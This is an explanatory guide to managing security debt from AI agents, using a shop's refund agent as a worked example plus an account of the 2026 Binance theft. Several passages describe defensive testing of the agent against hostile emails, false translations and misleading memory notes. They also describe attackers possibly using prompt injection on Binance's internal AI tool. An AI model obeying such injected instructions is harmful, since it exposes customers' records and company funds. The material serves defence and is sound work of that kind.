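Suppose a company has 300 known weaknesses open across its systems. It finds 40 more each month and closes 30, so its security debt grows by 120 weaknesses a year. If the team closes 10 per cent more, or 33 a month, the debt still grows by 84 a year.

| Closed each month | Growth in a year | Open after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 420 |
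| 33 | 84 | 384 |
| 40 | 0 | 300 |

To stop the debt from growing, the team would have to close a third more findings each month or cut new findings by a quarter. If AI-written code doubled new findings to 80 a month and the team still closed 30, the debt would grow by 600 findings a year.

Veracode reports that the typical organisation fixes around 10 per cent of its flaws a month and concludes that backlogs must keep growing. But if that percentage holds, the number of fixes rises with the backlog. If a team finds 40 new flaws a month, it falls behind while it has 300 open flaws and fixes 30, but at 400 it fixes 40 and the backlog stops growing. A team with fixed hours may not have time for the extra fixes, and if it stays at 30 a month, the backlog keeps growing.

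New findings don't always mean that a system has become less safe. A company's known security debt will jump when it buys a better scanner, although the flaws were already there, and the company will see no new findings if it stops looking.

Many companies may soon see such a jump. Computer Weekly quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, who expects a "forced correction" as skilled people use AI to exploit old technical debt at scale. The Record reports his advice to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates to fix newly discovered flaws. In 2013, Geer and Wysopal warned that companies could put off their security debt cheaply only until a "rate shock" suddenly raised its cost.

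The balance also gives every weakness equal weight. A team could close 40 trivial flaws a month and report that its debt had stopped growing, even though the forgotten laptop still held a key to 50,000 customer records.

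## Tracking and reducing security debt

Some of the shop's worst debts, such as the database key on a laptop, may not be on anybody's list. To reduce its security debt, a company first has to find the agents it already runs and give each one an owner. It then records their open weaknesses in one place, ranks them, and decides whether to fix each weakness, contain it, accept it again or retire the agent. *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem* (Underhill, 2026) points out that security teams still have to secure the agents already in use while AI leaders debate whether to slow development.

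### Finding the agents already running

No single record shows every agent, so it helps to compare four kinds:

| Records | What to look for | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Accounts and keys that sign in on a schedule, or whose owner has left | Agents that use an employee's own login |
| Network | Traffic to AI companies and MCP servers | Agents inside a supplier's product |
| Spending | Bills from AI companies, including small card payments | Free tools |
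| Code | Model libraries, prompts and settings files that list tools | Agents that staff build without writing code |

The marketing analyst's forgotten agent would appear in the identity records as a former employee's account that still signs in every Monday, and the translation service would appear in the network records. Searching the code may also turn up stray credentials. Shostack links to work by Shmulik Cohen and Matan Giladi of the security company Apiiro, who found that coding agents copy secrets into a hidden file and that thousands of them are on GitHub.

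Agents are easier to find if each has its own account. In October 2026, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, recommended giving agents separate identities and limited privileges, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026).

Comparing two searches also gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose a company finds 12 agents in its identity records and 10 in its network records, with 6 in both, for a total of 16. The network search found half of the 12 agents in the identity records. If it also found half of all agents, there are about 20, so about four are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because an agent that is hard to find in one set of records is often hard to find in the other.

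### Owners and a shared register

Every agent on the list needs an owner who still works at the company. If nobody claims an agent within, say, two weeks, the security team can suspend its credentials and see whether anyone reports a problem. Suspending the credentials is safer than deleting the agent because the team can restore access within minutes if the agent turns out to be needed.

Engineers usually record weaknesses in their ticket list, security staff in a scanner's report and the third-party risk team in its supplier files. The translation service, which nobody reported to the risk team, could be missing from all three. A shared register would record the problem in a single entry with one owner and one deadline.

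Here are four entries for the refund agent in January 2028, a year after its release:

| Rank | Weakness | Open since | Who could exploit it | Possible damage | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can look up any order by number | December 2027 | Anyone who sends an email | A stranger gets the name and address on any order | Engineering lead | Fix: remove the exception this week |
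| 2 | An engineer's laptop holds a copy of the database key | December 2027 | Anyone who gets into the laptop | Theft or alteration of all 50,000 records | Security engineer | Fix: replace the key this week, so that the copy stops working |
| 3 | Nobody has assessed the translation service | May 2027 | The service's staff, or anyone who breaks into it | Leaked emails; false translations that mislead the agent | Third-party risk manager | Contain: staff answer emails in Spanish until the review is finished |
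| 4 | The database supplier has not named its own suppliers, and the acceptance has expired | January 2027 | An intruder at a company the shop can't identify | Theft of all 50,000 records | Support manager | Ask the managing director to renew for three months, while the shop looks for another supplier |

The last entry needs a new signed decision, recorded the same way as the first acceptance. Until the managing director signs it, the register should show the risk as unaccepted.

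### Ranking by exposure and damage

The table ranks the four weaknesses by who can reach them and what they could do from there. Ranking by age would reverse the order, putting the supplier's missing list first and the two most urgent problems last. Ranking by severity score would not work, because a code scanner would not score any of them.

Scores are more useful for ordinary code, but prioritising by severity alone still wastes effort. In Veracode's 2026 data, 19.5 per cent of flaws were of high or very high severity, and 11.3 per cent were also likely or very likely to be exploited. A team that prioritised only by severity would therefore spend about four in ten of its fixes on flaws that were not rated as likely to be exploited. Age is also a poor guide, because some of the roughly 10 per cent of flaws that stay open for more than five years may be trivial.

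Veracode adds a third consideration: whether the flaw is in one of the company's "crown jewels", the systems whose failure would hurt it most. It also accepts that a team may decide never to fix some flaws. This advice is sensible, but Veracode is a vendor reasoning from its own counts of flaws, which can't show that companies that rank flaws this way suffer fewer breaches.

### Removing permissions first

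The order-lookup exception is first in the register partly because removing it would help with several threats at once. Without it, the agent could not disclose a stranger's address, whether the cause was a hostile email, a false translation, a misleading note in memory or the model's own mistake. A filter for hostile emails would do nothing about false translations. Removing the exception also means the team doesn't have to predict which of these threats will occur.

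Removing a permission can also break something people rely on. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security chiefs are struggling to rein in over-privileged agents. The shop added the exception so that the agent could help people whose presents had not arrived. Before removing it, the engineering lead should check the logs for recent use and ask the support manager who will answer these customers' emails. If the agent has used the exception for only three genuine customers since the Christmas rush, staff can easily handle such requests themselves.

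The argument for starting with permissions is based on how agents work and on professional opinion. It seems strong for permissions that nobody uses. If the agent uses a permission every day, the team has to weigh the risk of keeping it against the loss of the function it supports.

### Making time for repayment

Fixes tend to lose out to new features unless somebody reserves time for them. Take the company with 300 open weaknesses that finds 40 more each month, and suppose it has ten engineers, who work about 200 days a month between them. If a typical fix takes half a day, the effect of reserving time would be:

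| Time reserved | Fixes a month | Change in the backlog each month |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 30 | +10 |
| 10% | 40 | 0 |
| 15% | 60 | −20 |

If the company reserved 15 per cent, it would clear its backlog in 15 months. It may not need to clear everything, but at 7.5 per cent the backlog would grow each month, however carefully the company ranked the work.

Expiry dates prevent some debt from building up. If the engineer who added the order-lookup exception had set it to end on 15 January, nobody would have had to remember to remove it. The date has to be in the software that grants the access, as with the refund tool's expiry date. The owner also needs a warning before access ends. An agent that loses access on a busy Saturday should pass its cases to staff so that customers still get an answer.

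A company can also limit new agents while its security debt is high. For example, a team with an overdue entry in the top two ranks could keep its existing agents but not launch another. Managers who want new features would then see the consequences of delaying fixes. The limit also gives staff a reason to hide weaknesses or build agents in secret, so the company should not punish people who report their own. The limit should depend on serious overdue entries, because a limit based on the total number of entries would encourage teams to stop looking for weaknesses.

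These rules are based on arithmetic and professional judgement, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of companies that follow them with companies that don't. There is better evidence that fixing a particular weakness can stop attacks. At New York City Cyber Command, for example, a second login step stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.

### Retiring an agent completely

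Switching off the marketing analyst's agent takes a moment, but its access could survive for years. A full retirement has several steps:

1. **Check what depends on it.** The security engineer asks in the staff chat whether anyone still uses the Monday summaries, and looks for other programs that read them.
2. **Save the logs.** Investigators may need them later, so they go into protected storage with a deletion date.
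3. **Cancel the credentials.** These include the analyst's old account, the key to the language model and any tokens that other services issued. Changing the account's password may leave the tokens working.
4. **Remove the connections.** The chat service should stop accepting posts from the agent, and other systems should drop any rules that let it in.
5. **Delete the memory.** The agent's notes may contain customers' names from the reviews. If another agent reads those notes, the engineer has to deal with that first.
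6. **Clear the supplier's copy.** The third-party risk team asks the AI company to delete stored prompts and files, gets written confirmation and closes the account.
7. **Test the result.** The engineer tries each old credential and checks that it fails, then removes the agent from the map and the register.

The last step matters because a supplier's settings page may show a connection as removed while an old token still works. If nobody can list the agent's credentials, the company should replace any shared key the agent could have used.

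### Retesting when a model or tool changes

*Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) collects the views of seven technology leaders on the challenges of 2027, including changing models and agents' permissions. Their advice to retest when models change is practitioner opinion, but it applies to the shop's estimate that 2 per cent of hostile emails succeed. That estimate came from one version of one model and may not hold for another.

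The AI company gives six months' notice before it retires a version, so the shop can test the replacement on a copy of the agent while the old version is still running. The shop should send both versions the same hostile emails and ordinary claims.

Small differences between test results are hard to interpret. In the earlier test, 8 of 400 hostile emails won a refund. If 16 of 400 succeeded against the new version, the measured success rate would double, but two equally resistant versions would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten. The shop should treat the result as a warning and run more tests before it switches, because wrongly trusting a weaker model would do more harm than another day of testing.

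Changes to tools need a different check. If the parcel-tracking firm adds a field to its replies, the engineers should repeat the tests that involve tracking, then consider what the new field makes possible when combined with refunds and memory. If the layout of the approval screen changes, they should test it with the supervisor rather than with 400 hostile emails.

The refund tool currently checks only whether the managing director's acceptance has expired, so it does not detect changes to the model or the tool descriptions. The engineers could add a check that compares the model version and tool descriptions with the ones the team tested. If anything differs, the tool would send refund requests to staff until someone approves the new combination. The shop still needs its regular tests, because this check would not detect a model that changes under the same name.

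### Measures that help and one that misleads

A few numbers can show whether the routine is working:

- the share of agents whose owner has confirmed in the past three months that they are still needed;
- the number of highly ranked weaknesses that are past their deadline;
- the share of each agent's permissions that it has used in the past 90 days;
- the time it takes, in a drill, to cut off an agent and confirm that all its keys have stopped working.

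The total number of findings can be misleading. It rises from zero to four when the shop compiles its register, although the shop is safer for knowing about them. It can also fall without anyone fixing anything, for example if someone merges ten entries into one.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, which North Korea denies. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the account that Binance published on 3 November:

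| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team (A) clicks on a malicious search advert and installs a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Binance notices, replaces the computer and changes the related credentials. |
| September | A fake recruiter persuades a second engineer (B) to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. It contains malware that the computer's security software misses. |
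| 20 October | The attackers use B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the computers of A and a third engineer (C). A's computer holds a token that can deploy software. |
| 29 October | From C's computer, the attackers use A's stolen credentials to deploy a program that starts the theft. Five wallets send out 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes. |

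The June incident was a chance to reopen the threat model. Replacing the computer and changing its credentials dealt with the attackers' existing access, but they had already learned who worked on the wallets and what those people did. A team that reopened its threat model could have asked how an attacker might use this knowledge and what each wallet engineer's computer could reach. Those questions might have drawn attention to deployment tokens on laptops, and to what the internal AI tool would do for someone who had taken over an employee's computer.

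It is easier to see afterwards which attacks warranted a full review. Binance counted 57 suspected North Korean attacks that it detected and prevented in 2026, and it could hardly have fully reviewed each one. A reasonable rule would be to reopen the threat model whenever an attacker reaches someone who can move money or change live systems, even if the attack seems to have failed.

According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and Binance had to build new procedures during the attack to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Makhana Mornings suggests a drill to check that revoking an account ends its access to everything it could reach. For the refund agent, that would mean cancelling its keys when there is no incident and checking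 whether any of its requests still succeed.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system. Those changes create a new system, which needs its own threat model.

### Ori Segal's reading, and what remains unknown

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the new element in the Binance hack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the other steps were familiar, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that "none of it required a model". More security experts have asked what attackers can do with their own AI than what they can do with a company's.

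Segal advises running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also advises companies to promise in advance not to punish an employee who ran something harmful while looking for another job, because reporting the problem means admitting to job-hunting. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it benefits from concern about fake interviews, although neither piece of advice requires its product.

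Binance's findings are preliminary. Its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentioned one engineer's compromised laptop. Four days later, the account of the incident included three engineers' computers and an AI tool. A team that updates its threat model after an incident should therefore expect to do so more than once.

Makhana Mornings points out that the investigation has not established that an AI planned or carried out the theft. Muncaster's summary also doesn't explain how the attackers used the internal tool to reach the other two computers. They may have tricked it with a prompt injection, or given it instructions as the logged-in engineer. Narrower permissions for the tool would help in either case, but better resistance to prompt injection would help only in the first. It is also unclear whether the attackers could have managed without the tool.

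At the shop, the comparable case is the laptop with the database key. An intruder on that laptop might not need to search for the key, because a coding agent with access to the engineer's files could find it on request.

### Whether AI-assisted repair will clear the backlog

AI can also help to reduce security debt. A coding agent can write and test a fix for a simple flaw in minutes. Veracode, which sells such a tool, is optimistic that AI-generated fixes could reverse the growth in debt. If AI halved the time each fix takes, the company that reserves 10 per cent of its engineers' time could make 80 fixes a month instead of 40, and would clear its 300 weaknesses in under eight months.

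That assumes it still finds only 40 new weaknesses a month. If AI tools also doubled the number found, the backlog would stay at 300, and if they tripled it, the backlog would grow by 40 a month. Shostack links to an article by Angela Gunn on how a surge in AI-discovered bugs is already straining security work at Microsoft.

In Veracode's figures from early 2026, the top performers fixed 16.2 per cent of their flaws a month, slightly less than the 16.5 per cent of a year before. The figures showed no breakthrough yet, but they mostly reflect older AI tools and are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

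A surge of AI-found bugs could still be good news in the long run. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and finding them faster brings forward work that the owners would have to do anyway. The danger is greatest before the owners release their fixes, when attackers can find the same flaws.

Someone also has to check that a fix doesn't break anything, and human review was already falling behind at the company He and colleagues studied. Flaws in third-party code can be even harder to fix, because updating one library may break another.

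AI-assisted repair will probably reduce the backlog of ordinary code flaws, especially where good tests exist. It will do less for the refund agent's register. A coding agent could delete the order-lookup exception in a minute, but the support manager still has to decide who will answer the emails about missing presents. The other three entries need a new key, a supplier review and an answer from the database company, which has avoided giving one for a year.
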